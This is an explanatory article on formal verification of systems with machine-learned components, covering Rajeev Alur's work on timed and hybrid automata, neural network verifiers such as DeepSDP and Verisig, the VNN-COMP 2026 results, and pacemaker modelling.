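# Formal verification and program synthesis for machine learning: the work of Rajeev Alur and collaborators

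## Formal methods and why learned models resist them

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking computer systems. Formal verification proves that every behaviour of a system's mathematical model meets a written requirement, or finds a behaviour that does not. Program synthesis automatically searches for a program that meets such a requirement or fits a set of examples. Chip designers routinely use verification, but these techniques are much harder to extend to systems with machine-learned parts, such as a neural network that sets an insulin dose. Rajeev Alur, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), has worked on that problem with colleagues since the late 2010s.

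### A ten-second alarm

Suppose a bedside monitor measures the oxygen in a patient's blood and must sound an alarm within ten seconds whenever the level falls below 90 percent and stays there. That requirement, written precisely enough for a computer to check, is a *specification*. The *model* is a mathematical description of the device. In this example, the monitor takes a reading every four seconds, triggers the alarm after two low readings, and needs up to one second to start the siren. In the worst case, the oxygen falls just after a reading. The first low reading then comes about four seconds later and the second after about eight, so the siren starts within about nine seconds and the design meets the specification.

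Now suppose the sensor is loose and can lose one reading. The oxygen falls, the reading at four seconds is low, the one at eight seconds goes missing, the one at twelve is low, and the siren starts at thirteen. A concrete run like this, which violates the specification, is called a *counterexample*. It is more useful to an engineer than a bare verdict of "unsafe" because it shows which event to guard against.

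A checker is *sound* if it never declares a system safe when its model can violate the specification. A checker that reported "safe" after simulating falls at a hundred random moments, without ever simulating a dropped reading, would be unsound. A sound checker may still reject safe designs, and its proofs cover only the model. If a weak battery delays the real siren by a further three seconds, the alarm can come as late as the twelfth second even though the proof is correct.

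Model checking automates the search. *Model Checking*, the 2007 Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, describes its ingredients: a language for specifications, an encoding of the system as a state machine, and an exhaustive search of the machine's states. With time counted in whole seconds, the alarm has a few hundred states at most. Each records the seconds since the last reading, the low readings so far, whether the siren is on, and the seconds since the oxygen fell. A computer can visit all of them in an instant. If it reaches a state in which eleven seconds have passed without the siren sounding, the path to that state is the counterexample.

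The number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten independent monitors with 300 states each have 300<sup>10</sup> joint states, about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Researchers in model checking, Clarke and Emerson's field, call this *state explosion*. Listing states one by one is practical only up to about a million. Since the late 1980s, model checkers have handled far more, partly through two techniques that exploit regularities in the system. One stores huge sets of states as compact logical formulas, and the other, abstraction, drops details that don't affect the requirement.

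### Describing time and physics

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about order and time. Its basic operators are G, "always", and F, "sometime". "The siren and the all-clear light are never on together" becomes G¬(siren ∧ clear). This is a *safety* property, meaning that nothing bad happens. A *liveness* property, such as F goal, means that something good eventually happens. The plain version of the alarm requirement, G(low → F alarm), is useless because it sets no deadline, so a siren that starts days late still satisfies it. Real-time temporal logics add a time limit: G(low → F<sub>≤10</sub> alarm). Such limits can make the checking problem unsolvable by any algorithm. Alur and his co-authors worked out which restrictions avoid this, according to SIGACT's *2024 Knuth Prize* (2024), the citation for a career award he received.

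Counting in whole seconds is also a simplification, because oxygen can fall 0.3 seconds after a reading. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, gave state machines real-valued clocks. A transition can reset a clock to zero and can carry a condition on the clocks' current values. For example, a model of a channel that delivers each message 3 to 5 time units after receipt resets a clock on receipt and allows delivery only while the clock is between 3 and 5. Clocks take infinitely many values, so a checker can't search them one by one. Alur and Dill therefore grouped the values into finitely many regions. When conditions compare clocks only with whole numbers, a pair of clocks at 2.3 and 5.7 allows the same future sequences of events as a pair at 2.4 and 5.6, because the whole parts agree and the fractions come in the same order. The checker searches the regions, and its answer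 is exact for continuous time, but the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of clocks.

Unlike clocks, which all run at the same steady rate, temperature and blood glucose change at varying rates. A *hybrid system* combines discrete modes with variables that change continuously according to differential equations. *Formal Verification of Hybrid Systems* (Alur, 2011) uses a thermostat as the example. While the heating is on, the temperature T follows dT/dt = k(70 − T). The thermostat may switch the heating off once T reaches 68 and must do so before T exceeds 70. The thermostat and the room form a *closed loop*, each reacting to the other. Verifying safety means checking whether the *reachable set*, all the states the system can get into from given starting states, stays inside a set of safe states.

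No algorithm can always settle that question for hybrid systems in general. Many tools therefore compute a set that is certain to contain the reachable set. They enclose a short stretch of the system's motion in a polyhedron, push its faces outwards until nothing can escape, and repeat for the next stretch. If this padded set contains no unsafe state, the system is safe, so the method is sound. If it does contain one, the violation may be real or may be a *spurious* counterexample, an artefact of the padding. The computation needed for operations on polyhedra also grows exponentially with the number of variables. In 2011, Alur gave a helicopter controller with 28 dimensions as an example of what the most scalable methods could handle. An alternative avoids the step-by-step calculation but requires a person or program to find a *barrier*, a boundary between the starting states and the unsafe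 ones that the system's motion can cross only in the safe direction.

### What a neural network breaks

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe formal verification as typically taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to verify. The verifier reports whether the system satisfies the property in that environment and, if it does not, usually provides a counterexample. A learned component complicates all three inputs.

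A neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. The weights are learned from data and describe the network completely, so in one sense they are already a perfect model of it, but they lack readable structure. In the alarm's program, an engineer can point to the counter of low readings and ignore the code that draws the screen, but no single weight in a network has such a distinct role. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, likens a deep network, "crudely", to a complex structure of if-then-else statements that a person would be unlikely ever to write. The comparison is nearly literal for one common design, in which each unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Each unit is then a two-way branch, so a hundred units allow up to 2<sup>100</sup> combinations.

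Wing also calls learned models inherently probabilistic, which goes too far for a trained controller or classifier with fixed weights. Such a model always gives the same output for the same input, and proofs about networks depend on that. Much of the uncertainty is in the data.

Specifying the property to verify is a deeper problem. No formula defines which X-rays show pneumonia, and if one did, nobody would need to train a network to recognise them. Seshia and colleagues advise specifying the whole system instead. For example, a self-driving car must keep a minimum distance from every object, a requirement that can be stated without referring to the vision software. This approach works where a physical quantity, such as blood glucose level, can measure the harm, but it helps less where the network's answer is itself the product, as with a diagnosis.

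Researchers often fall back on *local robustness*, the property that small changes to an input leave the output the same. One tool for proving it is the *Lipschitz constant*, a bound L on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · |x − y|

If a network's pneumonia score has Lipschitz constant L = 2 and lies 0.3 above the decision threshold, no change to the X-ray smaller than 0.15 can flip the decision. This does not show that the decision is correct, since a network that labels every X-ray healthy is also perfectly robust.

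The environment of a learned model is also hard to specify. When verifying a device driver, engineers can let the environment do anything within stated bounds, including things that never happen in practice. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the relevant variables, and such a permissive environment model would produce too many spurious bug reports. Wing proposes making the data an explicit input to the verification problem, because a learned model is meant to work only for certain kinds of data, which must be specified. But a description of unseen data rests on much the same assumptions as the model itself. Wing suggests checking the description by separate statistical methods, or starting from one simple enough to inspect by hand. Neither can rule out *distribution shift*, in which the data a model receives in use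 differ from the data used to build it.

*Reinforcement learning* adds a further mismatch. A program learns by trial. It acts, receives a number called the *reward*, and adjusts its *policy*, the rule that picks an action in each state, to raise the total reward it can expect. Seshia and colleagues point out that goals in machine learning are stated as quantities to optimise, while formal specifications are typically true or false. Suppose an insulin policy earns one point for each hour of good glucose and loses ten for a dangerous low. A policy with twenty good hours and one dangerous low each day scores 10, while a cautious policy with nine good hours and no lows scores 9. Training therefore favours the first policy, even though it violates "glucose never falls dangerously low" every day. A larger penalty would reverse the order, but the designer has to guess how large it must be.

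### Kinds of assurance

In February 2025 Alur organised a workshop at Penn for researchers in the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems, along with specialists in machine learning theory and language models. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes several kinds of assurance and gives the weaknesses of each. The bedside alarm can illustrate the differences if a neural network now decides when to trigger the siren.

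A *worst-case guarantee* holds for every input in a stated set. For example, a guarantee might be that the siren starts in time for all oxygen traces within given bounds. The field's popular benchmark is ACAS Xu, a family of networks that prevent mid-air collisions between unmanned aircraft and other aircraft. Proofs of worst-case guarantees scale badly, need assumptions about the environment, and often cannot handle properties that lack a formula. Workshop participants also worried that exaggerating the worst case makes systems overly cautious and so less safe. For instance, staff learn to ignore an alarm that is always sounding.

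With a *probabilistic guarantee*, the property holds with at least a stated probability, under assumptions about how the data arise. This suits complex systems and uncertain surroundings better, but it can miss rare events, and distribution shift undermines it. This is a serious problem in medicine, where any new patient may differ from those in the training data. Even a high stated probability can allow frequent failures. A guarantee of 99.9 percent per patient-hour permits a failure roughly every two days in a ward of twenty patients, which accumulates 480 patient-hours a day. Alur and colleagues add that such guarantees are hard to combine with conventional verification when a system mixes AI with ordinary software.

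*Runtime assurance* checks the deployed system as it operates. A monitor compares each run with the specification, and a shield can block an action that would violate it, so designers don't have to predict every situation in advance. The weakness is that the true state of what is being monitored is often unavailable at run time. For example, a monitor can record to the millisecond when a low-oxygen alarm sounds, but if the sensor has slipped off the patient's finger, there is no record that the oxygen level fell.

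Testing gives no formal guarantee. A system that raises no late alarms on a thousand replayed recordings may still raise one on the next. Test data may also need labelling by hand, adequate measures of coverage are lacking, and the test conditions may not resemble real use. But a single failed test is a genuine counterexample, and falsification tools look for these by steering the search towards rare, critical failures.

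### Alur and his collaborators

Alur received his doctorate from Stanford in 1991 and worked at Bell Labs before joining Penn in 1997, according to *Rajeev Alur's Biography* from the University of Pennsylvania. After his work on timed automata, he helped introduce hybrid automata, the standard way to describe hybrid systems. In 2013 he and colleagues defined syntax-guided synthesis, a common framework for searching for program fragments that meet a logical specification. He received the 2024 Knuth Prize for this work. He directs the ASSET Center, Penn's centre for trustworthy AI, which was founded in summer 2022. By late 2023 the centre had more than 40 faculty members and 50 students, according to Penn Engineering. Its first annual symposium was on health care.

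Alur's co-authors on learned systems are listed in dblp's *Rajeev Alur*. He worked with Radoslav Ivanov, James Weimer, George Pappas and Insup Lee on Verisig, a 2019 method for verifying hybrid systems with neural network controllers. He has worked with Osbert Bastani, Kishor Jothimurugan and Suguman Bansal on training policies from logical specifications. Mayur Naik is his main collaborator on *neurosymbolic programs*, in which neural networks handle recognition and an explicit program reasons over their outputs. Eric Wong has also contributed to that work, and he, Anton Xue and Alur developed provably stable explanations of predictions. Xue also worked with Pappas and Alur on computing Lipschitz constants for deep networks.

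Some of these projects try to prove properties of an existing network, while others give the network less to do. Alur and Naik (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Systems for Trustworthy AI*, argue for the second approach because more data and larger models do not guarantee reliability. A guarantee has to cover every case, including failures that a high average accuracy can hide. In his talk slides, *Learning Symbols for Trustworthy AI*, Alur (2025) describes components written in classical programming languages as deterministic, 100 percent accurate and open to classical verification. This is true of the program alone, but a correct rule for scoring how ill a patient is will still give the wrong score if the network that supplies its input misreads a blood test.

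## Proving what a neural network controller will do

The easiest theorems to prove about a neural network controller concern the network on its own, without the system it controls. Given a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs, the question is whether

f(x) ∈ Y for every x in X.

For a network that brakes a car, X might be every situation where an obstacle is closer than ten metres and the car is moving faster than walking pace. Y might be every braking command above 80 percent. A verifier can prove the statement, find an input that disproves it, or run out of time.

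Local robustness is a question of this kind. X contains every image whose pixel values each differ from those of one chosen image by at most ε, and Y contains the outputs in which the correct label scores highest. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can stay the same or move one brightness level up or down. A 32 × 32 pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so X contains up to 3<sup>3072</sup> distinct images, a number with 1,466 digits. A proof covers all of them, far more than testing could. But it covers only the images in X. If the network classifies X-rays, for example, the next patient's X-ray will almost certainly fall outside X and need its own proof.

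### Bounding a network with quadratic inequalities

One family of proofs combines known facts about each unit into a fact about the whole network. Take the smallest possible case, a single unit with output z = max(0, x). The claim to prove is that the output is never larger in size than the input, or z² − x² ≤ 0. A known fact about the unit is that z(x − z) ≥ 0. (Either z equals x or z equals zero, so the product is always zero.) Now add twice the fact to the claim:

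2z(x − z) + (z² − x²) = −(x − z)²

The right-hand side is minus a square, so it is never positive. The first term on the left is never negative, so the second can't be positive, as claimed.

The proof depends on choosing the multiplier 2. When there are hundreds of units and facts, a solver can search for such multipliers using a *semidefinite program*, a type of optimisation problem. The coefficients of the combined expression form a square matrix with roughly one row per unit, and the solver looks for multipliers that make this matrix *negative semidefinite*, meaning that the expression is never positive. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas built a verifier called DeepSDP on this idea. Unlike many other verifiers, it can express requirements that relate the output to the input quadratically, such as a limit on how much the network can amplify a signal.

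The method is sound but incomplete. If the solver finds suitable multipliers, the property holds. If it finds none, "nothing can be said" about the property (*Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, 2021), because the constraints used to describe the units also allow behavior that the units cannot produce.

The other weakness is the computation required, since the time to solve such a constraint typically grows at least with the cube of the matrix's size. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, tested this on networks trained to imitate a cart balancing a pole. Each pass through such a network predicts the cart's motion over 0.05 seconds, and chaining copies together gives a longer prediction and a deeper network. Chaining three copies of their larger network gives 12 hidden layers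 of 40 units, and the constraint's matrix then has 485 rows. DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on this network, even on a server with 692 gigabytes.

Most entries of that matrix are zero, however, because each layer feeds directly only into the next. The pattern of entries can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every row and a line between two dots wherever the matrix entry may be nonzero. The graph is *chordal* if every loop of four or more dots has a line joining two dots that aren't next to each other in the loop. If the graph is chordal, the solver can use a theorem of matrix analysis to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. There is one for each group of dots that are all joined to one another, counting only groups to which no other dot can be added.

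DeepSDP's graph narrowly fails the test because the requirement can link the first layer to the last, which closes a long loop with no shortcut. Xue and colleagues fixed this by treating some zero entries as if they might be nonzero, which joins the last layer to everything. Each cluster then consists of two neighbouring layers, the last layer and one constant. For the three-copy network, this turns one 485-row constraint into eleven constraints of at most 121 rows each. If the amount of computation grows exactly with the cube of a constraint's size, the solver has about a sixth of the work to do. A further split, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, separates out the last layer again and leaves at most 85 rows per constraint. Any proof it finds is valid. Xue and colleagues conjecture that it finds every proof the original would, and they saw no loss of accuracy in their experiments.

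The single and double splits were both much faster than plain DeepSDP on the cart networks, but the size of the gain depends on how DeepSDP's optimisation problem is written. DeepSDP often ran more than ten times faster after a software package converted the problem to its "dual" form. On the larger cart networks, this made it more than three times faster than the single split. Only the double split still scaled better, in runs of up to 30 copies, but the converted DeepSDP was fastest on shallow networks. Splitting also doesn't help with wide layers, because two neighbouring layers always end up in the same cluster.

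The same approach yields upper bounds on Lipschitz constants. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known. A crude upper bound is the product of the most each layer can stretch its input. For ten layers that each at most double their input, this bound is 1,024, but the true constant may be far smaller because the input one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most. A semidefinite program called LipSDP gives a tighter bound. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues split LipSDP's constraint in the same way. On 50 networks with random weights and 5 to 50 layers, the split version computed identical bounds. It was clearly faster from about 20 layers upwards, but not always faster at 10 or fewer.

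The first version of *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* also promoted a setting, τ, that accounts for more pairs of units, and raising it tightened the estimates by at least a factor of ten. A later version adds that, in general, only τ = 0 certifies the constant. If an estimate of L is ten times too small, the disturbance a classifier supposedly withstands is ten times too large. The speed gain at τ = 0 is unaffected. *ECLipsE*, by other researchers, later introduced another exact way to split up the problem, aimed at computation that grows with width as well as depth.

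### What network verifiers can handle in 2026

The tools that win competitions use *linear bound propagation* rather than semidefinite methods. They enclose each unit between two straight lines and carry the lines forward through the layers. Suppose a network adds two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), for x between −1 and 1. Its output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. Bounding each unit separately by 1 gives a bound of 2 for the sum, twice the true maximum. But the first unit lies on or below the line (1 + x)/2 and the second on or below (1 − x)/2. Adding these lines cancels the x and leaves a bound of exactly 1.

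In larger networks the bounding lines leave slack. The tools then *branch* by picking a unit, treating positive and negative inputs as separate cases, and bounding each case again. Within each case the unit's output is a straight line, so that unit adds no slack. The number of cases can double with every split, but graphics processors help because they can bound thousands of cases at once.

The annual VNN-COMP competition tests how well tools can verify neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the round held in Lisbon in July 2026. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, and a wrong answer lost 150 points. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, won. Vibecheck, from Stony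 Brook University, finished close behind. It is a "vibe-coded" verifier, meaning that an AI model wrote the code to a person's instructions.

Small networks are no longer very hard to verify. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark consists of 186 questions about 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 units. When researchers first posed these questions, answering them took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186, each within a limit of 116 seconds. They proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

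Image classifiers are harder to verify. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 80 percent of 200 robustness questions about networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers that sort thumbnails into 100 categories. The tool's own team had proposed this benchmark and had already removed the easiest questions. A new benchmark uses networks trained to make proofs easier, and deliberately includes many hard questions. The best tool settled 63 percent of those.

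Even a successful proof can bring disappointing news, as the figures for these specially trained networks illustrate:

| Images and permitted change per colour value | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

CIFAR-10 has only ten categories, and ordinary networks label well over 90 percent of its images correctly. Networks trained for provable robustness at 8/255 are much less accurate and still lack a guarantee on most images. A hospital would be unlikely to accept that tradeoff in a diagnostic classifier.

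The competition includes only small versions of transformers, the architecture behind language models. Its vision transformers have two or three layers, because the benchmark's designers shrank them to make verification feasible. A benchmark on medical chatbots avoids the problem of size by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the lists into two classes, for example to flag medical queries. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew a box around the resulting lists. The verifier must prove that the small network assigns every point in the box to the same class. The box contains points that correspond to no sentence, and a rewording the designers didn't think of may fall outside it.

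A sound algorithm doesn't guarantee a sound program. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer on the main benchmarks that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, had 94. Rounding is a subtler problem. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, while the deployed network rounds at every step, so the verifier and the network can disagree very close to a decision boundary. Under the 2026 rules, each counterexample was therefore checked by running the network in one fixed software environment. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want tools to output proofs that a separate, simpler program could check.

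### Turning a network into a hybrid system

A proof about a controller's output alone does not show that the controlled system is safe. For example, proving that the car brakes at more than 80 percent near an obstacle does not show that it will stop in time, which depends on its speed, the road and all the commands that follow. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a verified property of a model is useful in practice only once someone connects it to a requirement on the whole system.

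The requirement concerns the closed loop of the network and the *plant*, the engineers' word for whatever the network controls. A verifier can follow the loop by *unrolling* it, which means pushing a set of states through the network, then the plant, then the network again. But any excess width in the computed set compounds with each cycle. If each cycle makes the set 5 percent wider than it should be, after 100 cycles it is about 130 times too wide and will almost certainly include unsafe states.

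In 2018, the available network verifiers worked on piecewise-linear networks and could not represent a typical plant's nonlinear dynamics. Tools for hybrid systems could represent those dynamics but could not take a network as input. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer, Alur and colleagues, 2018) rewrote the network as a hybrid system so that those tools could analyze it together with the plant.

The method applies to networks built from the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

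σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

Its slope can be written in terms of its own value: σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). That is already close to a differential equation, which is the language of hybrid systems, but it describes change as the input x varies, whereas a hybrid system changes with time. Ivanov and colleagues therefore introduced an artificial time t that scales the input:

g(t, x) = σ(tx)

With x fixed, the chain rule gives the rate of change of g over time:

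dg/dt = x · σ′(tx) = x · g · (1 − g)

At t = 0 the input is zero for any x, so g starts at σ(0) = 0.5. At t = 1, g equals σ(x), the output of the unit. A tool can therefore evaluate a sigmoid by starting a variable at 0.5 and running this equation for one unit of time. The equation is quadratic and has no exponential, and hybrid-system tools handle equations of this kind well. The hyperbolic tangent, another common S-shaped function, has a similar equation.

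Each layer of the network becomes one mode of the hybrid system, in which all the layer's units run at once. Each unit has two variables, one for its weighted sum and the other for its value g. On entering a mode, the system computes the weighted sums from the previous layer's values, sets every g to 0.5 and sets the clock to zero. The equations run until the clock reaches 1, and then the system jumps to the next mode. In the last mode, it combines the final values into the network's output. Since every layer reuses the same variables, a network with L layers of N units needs only L + 1 modes and 2N variables, plus the clock and the output.

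A small example from the paper has two inputs, the first between 2 and 3 and the second between 1 and 2. Two sigmoid units compute

h₁ = σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) and h₂ = σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2),

and the output is u = 3h₁ + 5h₂. The hybrid system begins by computing the weighted sums. The smallest inputs give 0.9 for both units, and the largest give 1.4 and 1.5. Both values of g then start at 0.5 and climb for one unit of time. The first ends between 0.711 and 0.802, and the second between 0.711 and 0.818. The output therefore lies between

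3 × 0.711 + 5 × 0.711 ≈ 5.69 and 3 × 0.802 + 5 × 0.818 ≈ 6.49.

Checking the two extreme corners is enough here because every weight is positive and every sigmoid is increasing. In a real network with weights of both signs, raising an input increases the values of some units and decreases others, so a tool has to enclose the whole set of possible values as the set moves through the network.

Rewriting the network as a hybrid system introduces no error, because the system's reachable set is exactly the set of outputs that the network can produce. All the approximation comes from the tool that computes the reachable set. Ivanov and colleagues used Flow\*, which encloses the system's motion in *Taylor models*, which are polynomials with an error margin.

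They also showed that an algorithm can, in principle, always settle questions about the outputs of a sigmoid network with one hidden layer, provided that each input lies in a known interval and certain numbers derived from the weights and intervals are fractions. An engineer can meet the second condition by changing the weights imperceptibly. With more layers, exponentials appear inside exponentials, and such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture is true. This conjecture in number theory was unproved when the paper appeared. If every constraint may be off by a tiny chosen tolerance, the problem is solvable without the conjecture. These results don't cover running time, and they apply to the network alone, not the closed loop.

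### A car on a hill and a drone among obstacles

Mountain Car is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. An underpowered car sits in a valley and must first reverse up the hill behind it to gather enough momentum to climb the one in front. Its position p and velocity v change at each step according to

p<sub>k+1</sub> = p<sub>k</sub> + v<sub>k</sub>

v<sub>k+1</sub> = v<sub>k</sub> + 0.0015u<sub>k</sub> − 0.0025 cos(3p<sub>k</sub>)

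where u, between −1 and 1, is the network's command to the engine. Reaching the goal earns 100 points, and every step costs 0.1u², so hard acceleration is expensive. By convention, a controller has solved the task if it averages at least 90 points over 100 consecutive trials from random starting positions between −0.6 and −0.4.

Ivanov and colleagues set a stricter standard of at least 90 points from every starting position in that range. Their controller had two hidden layers of 16 units. They divided the range into 13 intervals because the network behaves quite differently at the two ends, and a single set covering all those behaviours would have spread too far. The tool proved the property for 12 of the intervals, in 8 to 24 minutes each, and showed that the car always arrives within 112 steps.

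The proof failed on the remaining interval, from −0.6 to −0.59. Padding could have caused the failure even if the controller was not at fault, so the researchers simulated the car from −0.6 and found a counterexample with a score of 88. For the starting positions between −0.6 and −0.59, they had neither a proof nor a counterexample. A controller with such a flaw can easily pass the conventional test, because a few scores of 88 barely change an average over 100 trials. Ivanov and colleagues suspected that training had included too few starts from that end of the valley, and suggested retraining with more of them.

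The other case study was a quadrotor, a four-rotor drone, that follows a planned route between obstacles. An optimising controller that plans ahead at every step would have taken too much computation to analyse, so the study replaced it with a neural network that imitated it. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units and chose one of eight combinations of pitch, roll and thrust. The property to verify was that the drone never strays more than 0.32 metres from its plan, which keeps it clear of every obstacle.

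The drone could start up to 5 centimetres off the plan in either horizontal direction. The researchers divided that square into 16 boxes and proved the property for all of them over 30 control steps. Each proof took between 11 and 59 minutes, for a total of about seven and a half hours. The proofs were slow because of the eight-way choice of action. When different states in a set led to two different actions, the tool had to follow both, and the number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the length of the flight. The guarantee covers only one route, in a model with no wind, for a drone that starts with no velocity relative to its plan.

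A separate test compared running times on networks alone, with 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 128 units per layer. The rival approach replaced each sigmoid with about 100 straight pieces and passed the result to an industrial optimiser. This approach was faster than Verisig on small and shallow networks, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew proportionally.

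### From the model to a physical car

Both case studies gave the controller exact measurements of position and speed, but many real controllers have to work from raw sensor data. In *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller*, a case study from 2020, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues worked with a small racing car that steers by LiDAR, a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface along many laser rays. The network received these distances directly and set the steering angle.

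Verifying such a loop requires a plant model that predicts the length of every ray. The formula for that length depends on which wall the ray hits. If a small uncertainty about the car's position means a ray could hit either of two walls, the tool must follow both cases. The researchers trained a dozen networks with two reinforcement learning algorithms. The best verification tools of the time could handle about 40 rays, while a typical scan has 1,081.

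They then drove the physical car with these controllers. Where the surroundings resembled the model, the verification results correlated strongly with safe driving. Elsewhere, the physical LiDAR had faults that the model left out, and the researchers identified patterns of faults that could make a car unsafe. The proofs were still correct, but they applied to a car whose sensor always works. Robotics researchers call this mismatch between modelled and real performance the *sim2real gap*. Improving the verifier cannot close it, but a better sensor model or training the controller on faulty scans can narrow it.

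Speed was easier to improve. Verisig 2.0, which largely the same team presented in 2021, reduces the error margin of a Taylor model, which tends to grow at each step. A plain error margin doesn't record how the variables depend on one another, so Verisig 2.0 uses a technique called *shrink wrapping* to absorb the margin into the polynomial, which does. It also changes coordinates to keep the set compact and spreads the work over many processor cores. On ten benchmarks it was more accurate than three other tools, and up to 21 times faster than one of them and 268 times faster than another.

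Even so, any method that follows the motion from start to finish will fail on a long enough journey. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) borrowed a method from program verification, where engineers check a large program one procedure at a time. They divided the racing track into five kinds of segment, such as a straight or a turn, and trained a separate small controller for each. For each kind of segment, they proved that if the car enters within a certain range of positions and headings, it will not crash and will leave within the range that the next segment requires.

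Together, these statements show that if the car starts within the first segment's range, it stays safe on any track made of the five kinds of segment, in any order and of any length. Each proof follows the car through only one segment, so the padding doesn't build up. An algorithm finds suitable entry and exit ranges. The car has only LiDAR readings to go on, so another network predicts which segment it is in, and the proof has to cover those predictions too. All the results were for a simulated car, so the guarantee didn't cover the sensor faults from the 2020 study.

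This strategy depends on splitting the task into a few types of segment with clear boundaries. A racing track divides naturally in this way, but controlling an automatic insulin pump does not, because the patient's meals, exercise and illnesses overlap.

### Proofs that do not follow the motion

A verifier can also avoid accumulated padding by searching for a *certificate*, a function of the state whose existence proves the property, so the verifier doesn't have to compute the motion. Barriers are one kind of certificate, and *Lyapunov functions* are another. Like stored energy, a Lyapunov function is lowest at the desired resting state and falls along every path towards it. Suppose each step of a controlled system halves its distance x from the target. Then V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at every step, from any starting point, which proves that the system settles at the target.

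For complicated systems, finding the certificate function is the hard part. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that uses a neural network as the certificate. A program trains the network on sampled states, and a logical solver then checks whether the required conditions hold at all states. The proof depends only on the solver's check, so the learning process doesn't need to be reliable. Some versions train the controller and its certificate together.

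That check covers every input in a set, which is the kind of problem network verifiers solve, and VNN-COMP now includes such problems. One benchmark covers nine common control tasks with two to six state variables, and combines the controller, the plant and the certificate into a single network. In 2026, three tools solved all 12 of its problems. Another benchmark tests whether a quadrotor model with a neural controller is stable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 80 of its problems, proving 68 and refuting 12, while the next best tool solved 9.

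To make the quadrotor problem fit, however, its designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them. Ivanov and colleagues considered doing the same in 2018 but decided against it, because it was unclear how a property of the approximation would carry over to the actual system being controlled. Unless someone also proves a bound on the approximation error, the 68 proofs apply only to the learned approximation of the quadrotor.

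## Checking medical devices against a model of the patient

In a medical closed loop, the plant (the system being controlled) is the patient, so the requirements that matter are about the patient. For example, the heart must not beat too slowly, and blood glucose must not fall too low. Checking these requirements takes mathematical models of both the body and the device.

Alur's early work on medical devices concerned an emergency infusion pump. Its software reads the blood pressure of a patient in shock and controls how fast the pump delivers fluid, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *CARA*. In *Formal specifications and analysis of the computer-assisted resuscitation algorithm*, Alur, Arney and colleagues (2004) rewrote the informal design requirements as state machines and translated these for automated analysis tools. A later study of pacemakers modelled the heart as well as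 the device.

### A pacemaker and a heart in one model

A normal heartbeat begins with an electrical signal in the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The signal pauses at a relay called the AV node and then reaches the ventricles, the lower chambers, which pump blood out of the heart. A dual-chamber pacemaker has one wire in an atrium and one in a ventricle. Each wire can sense a beat or deliver a pulse that causes one. The device's only information about the heart is the timing of events at these two points, which timed automata are well suited to model.

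In 2012, five Penn researchers, Alur among them, modelled the whole loop this way. In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues built the pacemaker from descriptions published by the manufacturer Boston Scientific. It has five timers:

| Timer | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 1,000 ms | Sets the longest gap between ventricular beats |
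| Atrium to ventricle | 150 ms | Paces the ventricle if no beat follows an atrial beat within this time |
| Upper rate | 400 ms | Delays a ventricular pulse until this long after the last ventricular beat |
| Atrial refractory | 100 ms | Stops atrial signals just after a ventricular beat from triggering a pulse |
| Ventricular refractory | 150 ms | Filters out ventricular signals just after a ventricular beat |

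Their first heart model consists of two automata, one for each wire. Each waits any length of time and then signals a beat. This "random heart" can produce every possible sequence of signals, including many that no living heart would produce.

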